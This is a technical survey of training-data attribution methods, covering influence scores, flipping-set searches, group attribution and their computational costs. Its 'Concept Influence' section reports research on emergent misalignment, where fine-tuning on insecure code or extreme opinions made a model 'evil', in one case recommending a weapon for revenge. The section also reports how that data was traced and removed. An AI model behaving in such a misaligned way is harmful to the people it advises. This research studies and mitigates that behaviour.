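| Point | $x$ | $y$ | Change in slope if removed alone | Change in slope if removed after P |
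|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 9 | −0.57 | |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 0.00 | −1.43 |
| A | 1 | 2 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| B | 1 | −2 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| C | 2 | −1 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| D | 2 | −4 | +0.21 | +0.31 |

The shortcut picks P and A, and removing them lowers the slope to 0.38. Removing P and Q lowers it to −1. The shortcut misses Q because Q lies exactly on the fitted line, so removing it alone doesn't change the slope. But once P is gone, Q is the only point keeping the slope positive. Removing P lowers the slope by only 0.57 if Q is present, and by 2 if Q has already been removed.

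The scores in the table are exact leave-one-out effects, so better estimates for single points would not help. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. As two neighbouring outliers move away from the rest of the data together, the sum of their separate effects shrinks to zero, while their joint effect generally does not.

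The shortcut can fail with influence scores even when the set has only one member. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1, then added one point a million units out along both axes, which changed the slope to nearly +1. An outlier that extreme pulls the line almost exactly through itself, which leaves it with a tiny influence score. The shortcut therefore removed an ordinary point instead of the outlier. Using exact leave-one-out effects solved this case, but not those with several outliers.

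These failures also occur in real data. Huang and colleagues fitted a line relating the activity of two genes across 65,539 data points from the visual cortex of mice. Removing 172 specific points changed the slope from 0.536 to −0.003. The shortcut failed to change the sign even when allowed to remove 656 points, whether it used influence scores or exact leave-one-out effects.

### Removing one example at a time

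An adaptive greedy search removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples, and repeats until it has removed $k$ examples. In the six-point regression, it removes P first. Q then has by far the largest effect, so the search removes Q next.

This search needs a refit for every example removed. On a simulated regression with 75,000 points and 50 variables, it took Huang and colleagues 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the shortcut with influence scores. But the search was the only method that passed all their tests, on both simulated and real data. They could make it fail only with data they had constructed to break it.

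Rescoring also helps when the effects of two removals offset each other. In a regression with more than one coefficient, removing the two examples with the largest individual effects can change the target less than removing only one of them. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the adaptive search finds the best pair in such cases if that pair includes the most influential single example.

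They also compared the two searches on a linear regression predicting the strength of concrete, a logistic regression classifying waveforms, and a small neural network recognizing handwritten digits. At every set size they tried, the adaptive search found sets with a larger average effect. For the neural network, they averaged over five models to reduce training noise and approximated the influence scores to save computation. The experiments are good evidence that rescoring helps, but they don't show that it finds the best set, which was unknown.

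The adaptive search never puts an example back, so it cannot undo a bad first removal. Suppose P and Q are both at (5, 7), A is at (1, 20), and B, C and D are at (1, −2), (2, −6) and (2, −8). The slope is again 1. Removing A alone lowers it by 0.32, slightly more than the 0.29 for P or Q, so the search removes A first. It then removes P or Q and ends with a slope of 0.15, whereas removing both P and Q would have given a slope of −1. If a third removal were allowed, the search would remove whichever of P and Q remained, and the slope would become negative.

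Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. Huang and colleagues argue that if removing three points out of 10,000 can overturn a conclusion, an analyst would worry almost as much as if removing two could. But someone who presents the set as the explanation of a prediction would name A, which isn't in the best pair.

Greedy searches are often guaranteed to achieve at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Q breaks this condition because its effect grows from nothing to 1.43 once P is removed. Tailor and colleagues obtain the guarantee by changing the objective. They greedily choose examples to maximize how much the set would reduce uncertainty about the prediction if the model had learned from that set alone. Their rule discounts near-duplicates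 of examples already chosen, so it produces a more varied set for a person to look at. Variety can be a disadvantage when the goal is to flip a prediction. For example, the bird classifier still predicts "sparrow" until both copies of the sparrow are removed.

### An exact search for one coefficient

For a single regression coefficient, there is now a fast method that finds the best set exactly. Konrad and Kuschnig start from a formula for the effect of removing a set, which for a line through the origin is

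$$\mathrm{LGO}(S) = -\frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the vertical distance of point $i$ above the line fitted to all the data. The numerator is a plain sum over the removed points. The interaction comes from the denominator, which shrinks as more points are removed.

To find out whether any set of size $k$ lowers the slope by more than some amount $\eta$, rearrange the formula. A set does so exactly when

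$$\sum_{i\in S}\left(x_i r_i + \eta\,x_i^2\right) > \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2$$

The right-hand side is the same for every set, and the left-hand side is a sum of one score per point, so for a given $\eta$ it is enough to sort the points by $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$ and test the top $k$. The method starts with $\eta = 0$, calculates how far removing the chosen set lowers the slope, uses that drop as the new $\eta$, and repeats until the set stops changing.

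For the original six points, the first round picks P and A, as the shortcut did, and gives a drop of 0.62. With $\eta = 0.62$, the scores are about 35 for P, 15 for Q and 1.6 for A, so the second round picks P and Q, for a drop of 2. The third round picks them again, which proves that no other pair gives a larger drop.

Choosing 100,000 points out of a million this way took less than 0.2 seconds. The method also handles regressions with several variables if the analyst first subtracts what the other variables predict and holds those adjustments fixed. It does not extend directly to neural networks, where the effect of removing a set has no such formula.

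Knowing the exact answer lets us check the greedy search. Konrad and Kuschnig reanalysed seven trials of small loans, including the Mexican one. In two of them, removing one observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect, and 15 removals were enough in all seven. The greedy search usually came close to the largest possible change, though it often removed different observations from those in the best set. In a trial in Mongolia, it missed one switch in the best set and then stayed well short of the largest possible reduction in the estimated effect as the sets grew. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues' results, because they tested only whether a method could reverse a sign by removing at most 1% of the data.

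### How few removals flip a classification

In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues ran an early large test of prediction flipping in neural networks. They trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, which would take about a week at their reported speed on a machine with eight graphics processors. For each test image, they fitted a datamodel to predict the classifier's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class.

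To find a flipping set for a test image, they removed the training images with the largest coefficients, retrained, and measured the average margin, repeating this for several set sizes. They then estimated the size at which the margin would reach zero and added 20% to be safe. They tested the resulting sets for 300 test images, and for more than 90% of these, the retrained classifier got the image wrong on average.

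For about half the test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images (0.5%) was enough to change the prediction. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as under 200.) For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The best of the other methods, which included influence functions and TracIn, estimated that changing the predictions for a fifth of the test images would take more than 600 removals each. Changing labels had a stronger effect than removing images. For half the test images, 35 wrong labels were enough to change the prediction.

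Datamodels also score images one at a time and take the top $k$, but they measure each image's effect when training on random halves of the dataset instead of the full set. The duplicate sparrows A and B would each get a coefficient of about one half instead of zero, because a random half of a large dataset lacks the other copy about half the time. With ten copies, each coefficient would be only about 1/512, which can be hard to distinguish from training noise.

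The confirmed sets put an upper limit on how many training examples must be removed to flip a prediction, since a better search might find smaller sets. The experiment also covered only one small image dataset and one kind of network, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

Later work avoided training thousands of models. Yang and colleagues used logistic regression and influence scores to search for flipping sets in five text-classification tasks. They used the shortcut to choose an initial set, updated the model's parameters as if those examples had been removed, and then searched within the set for a smaller flipping set. For film reviews represented by word counts, this reduced the average set size from 247 to 151 of the 6,920 training examples.

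When the features were word counts, retraining confirmed that removing the proposed set flipped the prediction for 91% of tweets but only 11% of student essays. The search rarely found a candidate set for the essays. When the features came from a neural network, the search proposed a set for 90% of tweets, but the prediction flipped for only 68%. Proposed sets therefore need to be checked by retraining, even for a simple classifier.

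The same kind of search can test rankings of AI models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Dropping 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first, and the method lists those votes for inspection. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert annotators and carefully written questions, were notably more robust.

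### What a flipping set explains

A flipping set supports the definite claim that the model would have given a different answer without these examples. Anyone who can retrain the model can test this claim. A ranked list doesn't establish what would happen if its members were removed together. Where training is random, the test needs several runs, and Yang and colleagues warn that the members of the set may also depend on the random seed.

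A prediction may have more than one smallest flipping set, as with the bird classifier that took a vote, and sometimes it has a great many. Suppose 20 similar photographs support a prediction, and it flips once any 12 of them are removed. The prediction then has 125,970 smallest flipping sets. A report should list all 20 photographs and say that removing any 12 would flip the prediction, rather than name just one of the sets.

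Near-ties cause a similar problem. Konrad and Kuschnig show that when two sets have almost the same effect, small errors in the data or the model can change which set has the larger effect while barely changing the size of that effect. The number of removals needed is therefore often more stable than the list of examples. Yang and colleagues found that this number also provides information that the model's confidence doesn't, since removing a few training examples could overturn some highly confident predictions.

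Small sets can be easy to interpret. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a classifier labelled a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training example would have corrected the label. That example was an unfavourable review that, like the favourable one, mentioned sex and drugs. Someone contesting the prediction could reasonably argue that this resemblance was superficial.

A reader may find nothing in common among 151 reviews or 250 photographs, because the search selects them only for their effect on the target. Konrad and Kuschnig caution that an influential set may point to contaminated data, a badly specified model, an unusual subgroup or a genuine finding, and that telling these apart takes knowledge of the subject. They suggest restricting the search to sets with some structure, such as clusters of similar examples or consecutive periods of time. The best structured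 set can't have a larger effect than the best unrestricted set of the same size, but a person would have a better chance of describing it.

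## What grouping saves in computation

Searching for an influential set of examples takes a lot of computation because there are so many candidate sets. A developer who divides the training data into groups beforehand avoids this search and has far fewer effects to measure than there are examples. How much computation this saves depends on how the developer measures the effects.

### Counting training runs

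Computing exact leave-one-out effects for $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs, one on all the data and one for each example left out. Exact leave-group-out effects for $k$ non-overlapping groups take $k+1$ runs. For 50,000 images in 500 groups of 100, that means 501 runs instead of 50,001. At the speed that Ilyas, Park and colleagues reported for their datamodels, the 501 runs would take about 17 minutes and the 50,001 runs about 28 hours.

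Training noise increases the saving from grouping. In the earlier case, measuring one example's effect took 80,000 runs, but measuring the joint effect of 100 such examples took only 8. Grouping also leaves 100 times fewer effects to measure, so the total falls from about four billion runs to about 4,000. In general, grouping saves a factor of $m^3$ for groups of $m$ examples with equal effects, or $m^2$ if the effects have random signs.

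Grouping saves even more computation for Shapley values. Computing them exactly takes at most 1,024 training runs for ten data sources, whereas for 50,000 individual examples the number of runs has 15,052 digits.

Even $k+1$ runs can be too many for a language model. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how language models learn grammar, researchers trained 275 models, nearly all to check attribution scores. The training took about 5,700 hours on H100 graphics processors, while computing the influence scores took 190 hours on slower ones. With $k = 500$, the 501 runs would take about 11,500 hours at the median of 23 hours per run.

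*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this retraining for image generators. The method trains one model on all the data, then fine-tunes a copy for each group so that the copy forgets that group but otherwise behaves like the original. A group's score is the difference between how well the original and the copy account for a generated image. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group, and it identified the main contributing groups more reliably than methods based on single images. Every group needs its own copy, though each copy only has to be made once.

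### One gradient for a whole group

Influence functions need no retraining, so their computation depends mainly on the number of gradients, normally one for each of the $n$ training examples. Summing individual scores by group, as Koh and colleagues did, saves no computation because it still requires all $n$ gradients.

Ley and colleagues instead calculate one gradient for each group's total loss. Their framework, Generalized Group Data Attribution, takes a partition of the training data into groups $S_1,\dots,S_k$ and a "property function", which is their name for the target $f$. The group influence function is

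$$\widehat{\mathrm{LGO}}(S_j) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\Big(\sum_{z\in S_j}\ell(z;\hat\theta)\Big)$$

Scoring a group with the gradient of its summed loss is faster than adding up its members' scores and gives the same answer, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

Grouping saves time because a graphics processor can calculate the gradient for a batch of examples in about the time it takes for one, provided the batch fits in memory. If at most 100 images fit, processing 50,000 images in groups of 100 takes 500 passes instead of 50,000. Larger groups save no more time, since 50 groups of 1,000 still take 500 passes.

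The group version of TracIn likewise uses one gradient per group for each saved version of the model. TRAK needs a further approximation. Ley and colleagues treat it as an influence function that replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix, which multiplies each example's gradient by itself and adds up the results. The group version multiplies each group's total gradient by itself:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell(z_i)\,\nabla\ell(z_i)^{\top} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_{z\in S_j}\nabla\ell(z)\Big)\Big(\sum_{z\in S_j}\nabla\ell(z)\Big)^{\top}$$

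Suppose a model has one parameter and a group contains two examples with gradients 3 and −3. They contribute 3² + (−3)² = 18 to the original matrix but (3 − 3)² = 0 to the group version. If both gradients are 3, the contributions are 18 and (3 + 3)² = 36. Doubling every group's contribution would only rescale the matrix. Groups should therefore contain examples with similar gradients.

### Speed and accuracy in practice

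Ley and colleagues tested the framework on credit applications (HELOC), handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and pairs of questions and sentences (QNLI), with models ranging from logistic regression to BERT, an early language model. They formed groups at random or by clustering the raw inputs, the model's internal representations, or the gradients at its last layer. Average group sizes ran from 1 to 1,024.

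The test of whether the scores found important data was to remove the highest-ranked 1% to 20% of the training examples and retrain. A larger drop in accuracy meant a better ranking. Clustering by gradient worked best, and on CIFAR-10 groups of 4, 16 and 64 did about as well as single examples. Random groups did worse. In the top-ranked random groups of 64, about half the members had positive individual scores and half had negative, so much of their influence cancelled out. In the top-ranked group formed by gradient, every member had a positive score.

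The reported speedups were mostly between 10 and 50 times, but they depended on the method. With LiSSA, which approximates the inverse Hessian, grouping only cut the time for CIFAR-10 from 827 to 443 seconds, because most of the time went to work on the Hessian, which grouping doesn't reduce. Ley and colleagues don't state whether their times include the clustering, which needs a last-layer gradient for every example.

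They also used the scores to prune training sets, removing the examples or groups that seemed least important. These are the results for TracIn after removing 75% of the data, with groups averaging 256 examples for HELOC and 1,024 for the others:

| Dataset | Accuracy, single scores | Accuracy, group scores | Time, single scores | Time, group scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 47.9% | 71.6% | 6.2 s | 0.09 s |
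| MNIST | 85.8% | 96.1% | 311 s | 6.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 87.5% | 492 s | 35 s |
| QNLI | 46.4% | 83.3% | 1,043 s | 100 s |

The gap in accuracy is weaker evidence for groups than it looks, because much of it comes from how badly the single scores did. On HELOC and QNLI, which are binary tasks, the models pruned by single scores did worse than random guessing. On CIFAR-10, replacing TracIn with an influence function based on the Fisher matrix cut the gap from 13.1 points to 0.7. The comparison also lacks a random-pruning baseline. On HELOC, accuracy after group pruning was almost the same with a quarter of the data removed (72.4%) as with three-quarters removed (71.6%), which suggests that most of the data were dispensable and that random pruning might have done as well.

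The results for mislabelled examples were more mixed. Ley and colleagues mislabelled some training examples, then checked the data from the lowest score to the highest. They plotted errors found against data checked and measured the area under the curve. A larger area is better, and random order gives about 0.5.

| Dataset and method | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
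| CIFAR-10, influence (Fisher) | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.573 | 0.569 |
| MNIST, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.529 |
| QNLI, influence (Fisher) | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.605 | 0.508 |
| HELOC, influence (LiSSA) | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.621 | 0.620 |

(The columns give the average group size. HELOC is for the smaller of two neural networks.)

Groups of 256 did worse than single examples in 17 of the 22 combinations of data, model and method. On MNIST and QNLI, small groups sometimes helped, but groups of 256 found labelling errors at barely better than chance. Grouping can work for this task because the gradient at the last layer depends on the difference between the model's prediction and the label. Photographs of cats labelled "dog" therefore tend to have similar gradients, and clustering can gather them into one group. When the groups are too large, they also contain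 many correctly labelled examples, which someone has to check.

### What a fixed partition leaves out

A group score can't be divided among the group's members afterwards. If a website turns out to harm a model, identifying the pages responsible takes new computation. Scores for single examples are more flexible, because a developer who has stored them can add them up by website and later by author.

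Overlapping groups also take more computation to measure. If every photograph has one of 500 sources, one of 10 classes and one of 200 annotators, measuring each source, class and annotator by retraining takes 711 runs. Measuring every combination of the three could take a million runs, more than the number of photographs. Murata and colleagues restrict their method to groups that don't overlap and leave overlapping groups to future work.

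Searching for a joint set of groups involves fewer candidates than searching for a joint set of examples, but still far too many to try them all, which is the problem fixed groups were meant to avoid. With 500 groups, there are 124,750 pairs and about $2.5\times10^{20}$ sets of ten.

How the data is grouped can change the scores. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes "shell company attacks", in which a data provider raises its total Shapley value by splitting its data into several groups. Suppose two sellers each offer copies of the same sparrow photograph, and any one copy is enough for the right answer. Each seller gets half the credit. If one of them registers two copies under separate names, each of the three groups gets a third, and that seller's share rises to two-thirds. The paper proposes a group value that prevents this.

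### The falling cost of single-example scores

Ley and colleagues compare groups with a method that runs a separate pass for every example. Newer software avoids those passes. When a network processes a batch, the backward pass already produces what is needed to reconstruct each example's gradient. For one layer, that gradient is

$$\nabla_W\,\ell = \sum_{t} g_t\,a_t^{\top}$$

where $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. The library dattri-LLM, by Liu and colleagues, records these two factors during ordinary training at almost no extra cost. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 512 tokens, the factors take 4.2 million numbers, a quarter as many as the full gradient. The library chooses whichever form takes less computation for each operation, and on average it ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

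Storage was another obstacle. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one example's gradient takes 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, EOGP, keeps only the directions in which training gradients vary most. It stores the gradient's sign in each direction as one bit, plus a scale for each layer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this cuts the storage per example from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. Compressed gradients for a million single examples would take less space than uncompressed gradients for two groups, not counting some large matrices that all the examples share.

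*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each layer's gradient to a small matrix and stores it as a column multiplied by a row, so a 32-by-32 matrix takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, this cut storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB and the time to answer 1,000 queries from 782 to 36 seconds, but slightly worsened the results. With 647 GiB of storage, the results were much better than the original method's, and a batch of queries took 470 seconds.

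| Method | Model parameters | Training examples | Storage | Time to process the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 7 billion | 2.2 million | 81 GiB | 68 hours, one H200 |
| LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million | 334 GiB | 186 hours, two H200s |
| EOGP | 32 billion | 1 million | 116 GB | 69 hours, one B200 |
| dattri-LLM with EK-FAC | 110 billion | 1 million | None needed | 50 hours, four H200s |

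The last two rows scale up measured speeds of 0.247 seconds per example for EOGP and 5.6 texts of 512 tokens per second for dattri-LLM. LoRIF and EOGP process the training data once and can then answer any number of queries. If dattri-LLM stores no gradients, it has to process the data again for each new set of queries. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) offer both options in one library and recommend storing gradients when there are many queries.

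These scores are practical to compute partly because they are approximate. On GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues measured a linear datamodeling score of 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, which compresses its gradients. MAGIC, which takes much more computation, scored 0.98. Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on 50 single examples, retraining GPT-2 with and without each one under 50 matched seeds. LoRIF's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. Heo and colleagues had to judge EOGP on their larger models by its agreement with EK-FAC, because retraining those models would have taken too much computation.

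Scoring a whole pretraining corpus still takes a lot of computation. *Under the Influence* sampled 5 million sentences for its grammar experiments instead of scoring everything, and LoRIF's large tests covered only fine-tuning data. Grouping doesn't avoid this, because calculating a group's gradient means processing every example in the group. Scoring either single examples or groups needs at least one pass through the data, which takes about as much computation as training on it once.

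It is also possible to measure groups and recover single scores from them. *STRIDE* describes a method that assigns 11.4 million training examples to 1,000 overlapping random subsets. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. It then looks for a short list of examples that would explain the effects of all 1,000 subsets on a prediction. If about 50 examples matter, the theory suggests that the number of subsets needed is on the order of

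$$50\,\ln\frac{11{,}400{,}000}{50} \approx 617$$

The method was more than 12 times as fast as the strongest competing methods on pretraining data. It relies on the effects of training examples being additive and on each prediction depending on few examples, so it would work poorly for a fact stated in thousands of documents.

For gradient-based scores, computation is no longer a strong reason to prefer groups. A pass that gives one score per group can now give one score per example with little more computation, and a developer can add those scores up later. Groups still have a large advantage when measuring the effect requires retraining. With a dozen data sources and enough computing power for 13 training runs, a developer can train once on all the data and once without each source. This measures what the model loses without each source, including the effects of interactions among the source's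 examples, which a sum of single scores would miss.

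## Forming groups that people can interpret

Computation aside, a developer may prefer groups because they can be easier to understand than single examples. Suppose a classifier misclassifies an X-ray, and the most influential training image comes from another hospital, shows a child, is slightly blurred and has a metal tag in one corner. Any of these features might explain the mistake, and the developer can't tell which from a single image. If 40 of the 50 most influential images have a tag but share little else, the tag is the most likely cause, and the developer can crop it out.

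This reasoning depends on how common the feature is in the training data overall. If 5% of all the training images have a tag, 40 out of 50 is striking, but if 80% do, we would expect 40 by chance. Grouping also can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. If every tagged image came from the same hospital, the cause might be the tag or something else about that hospital's images.

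A reader can also look for shared features in a ranked list of single examples. But *Concept Influence* points out that people see different patterns in the same examples, miss some patterns and find the ones they expected. A fixed rule for forming groups makes the search more systematic, though the rule limits which patterns can appear.

| Groups formed by | How to find the members | What a developer can do with the result |
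|---|---|---|
| Class | Read the labels | Rebalance the classes or collect more of one |
| Source | Use records of the website, hospital or archive | Drop the source or change its share of the data |
| Annotator | Use records of who, or which rule, labelled each example | Revise the instructions or relabel the examples |
| Feature cluster | Cluster the raw inputs or the model's internal representations | Look for a missing or over-represented variety |
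| Gradient cluster | Cluster the gradients of the examples' losses | Check for a shared labelling error |
| Concept | Collect examples that activate the same feature inside a model | Filter out or add data about that concept |

### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues studied two datasets where the groups came from how the data was built. The first contains sentences about chemicals and diseases, and the task is to predict whether the chemical causes the disease. The labels came from 28 labelling functions, which are short rules that either label a sentence or abstain. The researchers treated all the sentences labelled by one rule as a group. When several rules labelled the same sentence, they gave each rule its own copy and divided the sentence's weight equally between the copies.

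Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence on the test loss, but more precise rules, whose labels were more often correct, did not. This suggests that people writing such rules should aim for wide coverage, but Koh and colleagues warn that the finding is not causal. Each rule can give only one of the two labels, so removing a rule with wide coverage also changes the balance between the classes. Rules that gave the label "causes" improved predictions for test sentences with that label and worsened them for the others. The researchers measured influence on the two kinds of test sentence separately, because adding the two together would have hidden this pattern.

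The second dataset, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences that agree, contradict each other or do neither. Its 380 crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair. Here, the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 of the 392,702 examples and had a large negative influence.

Koh and colleagues are inconsistent about what this negative influence means. They define an effect as the loss after removal minus the loss before, so a negative value means that the worker's examples made the model worse. In the appendix, they likewise say that the worker lowered performance on many genres of text. But in the main text they report that retraining without these examples made overall performance worse, which would mean that the examples had helped. The most likely explanation is an error in the main text, but the result of the retraining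 remains uncertain.

The influence of a worker also varied by genre. The most prolific worker improved predictions for fiction but worsened them for many other genres, despite contributing about equally to each. More generally, workers who helped with fiction, face-to-face conversation and writing about the September 11 attacks tended to harm performance on travel writing, government documents and letters, or the reverse. A single score for each worker would hide this variation and be a poor basis for deciding whom to pay or dismiss. The workers' scores might also differ with a better model, since this very simple one averaged the meanings of the words in each sentence and was right only 50.4% of the time on a three-way choice.

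### Sources and topics in language-model training data

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text for training language models, also found that the quality of a source had little to do with its size. It tested this by training a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters on each source. It therefore changed the proportions, repeating 2.4 GB of abstracts from scientific papers six times but using only a quarter of the 35.5 GB from a library of biodiversity literature.

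Training on one source alone measures something different from the leave-group-out effect. A source may be too narrow to train a good model alone and still supply something the others lack. For example, *PashtoCorp* (2026) presents a 1.25-billion-word Pashto collection in which PDF books make up 0.6% of the documents but supply 35% of the distinct words, none of which occur in any other source.

The same researchers also retrained a language model, leaving out one of six kinds of source each time. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing the web pages raised perplexity the most, from 6.06 to 6.58. But it eliminated only four of the words that the collection shared with a standard dataset of names, so the importance of the web pages depended heavily on the target. The paper describes removing radio news as a slight improvement, but the resulting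 perplexity of 6.20 is worse than 6.06. Each model trained for only 400 steps, and training noise could account for a difference this small.

A source's influence can also change during training. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each training step moved a model towards its final parameters $\theta^*$:

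$$\|\theta^*-\theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the model's parameters before step $t$. The researchers divided this movement among the examples in the step and used a classifier to assign each example to one of 26 subject areas. At each stage of training, they took 100 examples from each area and checked which areas the top and bottom 5% came from. If subject made no difference, each area would supply about five of the 130 examples at each end.

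Early in training, science and computing were heavily over-represented at the bottom. Later, their share of the bottom fell and their share of the top tended to rise, while books and literature became more common at the bottom. The pattern was broadly similar across 18 versions of the Pythia language models. The early results are less certain because Nishida and colleagues estimated each example's contribution from saved versions of the model. In the smallest model, the correlation between these estimates and the exact values was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* also notes that movement towards the final parameters does not necessarily improve any particular ability.

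### Concept Influence

Records of source and subject don't help with a behaviour such as malice, which can appear in any kind of text. *Concept Influence*, written mostly by researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, addresses such cases. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. If the target is the loss on one malicious answer, the highest-scoring training examples often just share its words. The researchers therefore changed the target:

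1. Find a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a concept such as "evil".
2. Ask the fine-tuned model a set of questions, have another language model rate how evil the answers are, and select those with the highest ratings.
3. Use the strength of the concept in a selected answer $x$ as the target. If $a(x;\theta)$ is the model's activations at one layer, this is

$$f(\theta) = v^{\top}a(x;\theta)$$

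4. Score each training example with the influence function, choosing the sign so that a positive score means that the example strengthens the concept.

5. Pass the training examples through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Group the examples that activate the same feature and add up their scores.

The first four steps apply single-example attribution to a new target. Groups appear only in the last step, where each group's score is the sum of its examples' scores and so leaves out interactions between them.

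In one test, the researchers asked a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions how to get revenge. It recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. With the concept as the target, the top groups concerned slavery and racial oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and their influence came mostly from the misaligned half of the training data. *Concept Influence* interprets this as a case of ordinary influence functions responding to distracting words in the answer. The paper also reports that the top feature with the concept as the target scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature from ordinary influence functions, but that ratio means little because the two scores measure effects on different targets.

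The retraining experiments give stronger evidence for the new target. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on four datasets in which half the examples were misaligned. Removing the examples with the highest concept scores reduced the evil behaviour more reliably than removing those picked by ordinary influence functions. Training only on the most influential examples increased it. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on such a subset.

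A much simpler score sometimes worked as well. It leaves out the gradients and the Hessian and measures only how strongly an example activates the concept, $v^{\top}a(z)$. On a real collection of conversations, fine-tuning a model on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that were safest by the simple score also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an evil score of 0.8. The simple score sometimes failed completely on mathematics with deliberate mistakes, where the harmful examples don't look evil.

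All these experiments selected single examples. To test groups, the researchers removed every example that belonged to the highest-scoring concepts and retrained the model. Removing concepts chosen by the new method changed the evil score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions, especially when 25% to 80% of the data was removed. But the top fifth of the concepts covered 70% of the training examples. Only half of the dataset was misaligned, so at least two-sevenths of those examples were harmless. The experiment also compared two ways of scoring groups, so it doesn't show that removing groups works better than removing single examples.

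*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also looks for documents that activate features linked to misalignment, this time in pretraining data. The models' real training data were not public, so the researchers searched a similar open collection. They say their method identifies the kind of text that may have shaped the features, but they did not test this by adding or filtering out such text because that would have taken too much computation. Documents that activate a concept are easy to describe, but without such a test it is unclear whether the model learned the concept from them.

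### Errors with the same cause

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups the test cases that a model gets wrong, rather than training examples. The aim is for the errors in each group to be "wrong for the same reason", which the paper defines as the training data influencing them in a similar way.

One could describe each error by a list of the influence of every training example on it, but for a million training examples that list has a million entries. The researchers shorten it by approximating the inverse Hessian as $M\Lambda^{-1}M^{\top}$, which keeps only a small number of directions, usually 100. They then represent each example by

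$$\mu(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2}M^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The product $\mu(z')^{\top}\mu(z)$ approximates the influence of training example $z'$ on test case $z$, so training examples affect test cases with similar vectors in similar ways. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the test cases into groups. For a group with many errors, the method lists the training examples that raise the group's total loss most.

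On a benchmark of 1,235 models with deliberate faults, the method beat the previous best method in eight of nine combinations of data and fault. When the fault was a shortage of one kind of natural image, 65% of the top ten images in its groups belonged to the affected kind, compared with 40% for the earlier method. On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the known weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best competitor. However, 15% of the weaknesses it reported were false, compared with 7% of the competitor's.

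The method also found errors whose cause would have been hard to guess. In one group from ImageNet, a classifier had mislabelled both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The most harmful training images came from several classes, but all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. In a collection of news articles, one group contained 45 business stories that the model had classified as "world", perhaps because they named countries. Another contained 139 stories about technology companies. Most were labelled "science/technology" but the model predicted "business", and the labels themselves may have been wrong.

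An experiment on hand X-rays shows how hard it can be to identify a single cause of a model's errors. Wang and colleagues added a tag, stripe or blur to every training image from one age group, but not to the test images. The method found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the most harmful training images had the added signal. But every training image from that age group had it, so we can't tell from this figure whether the signal or the age group caused the errors. The researchers acknowledge that users must work out for themselves which feature of the harmful images matters.

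### Harmful examples inside a harmless group

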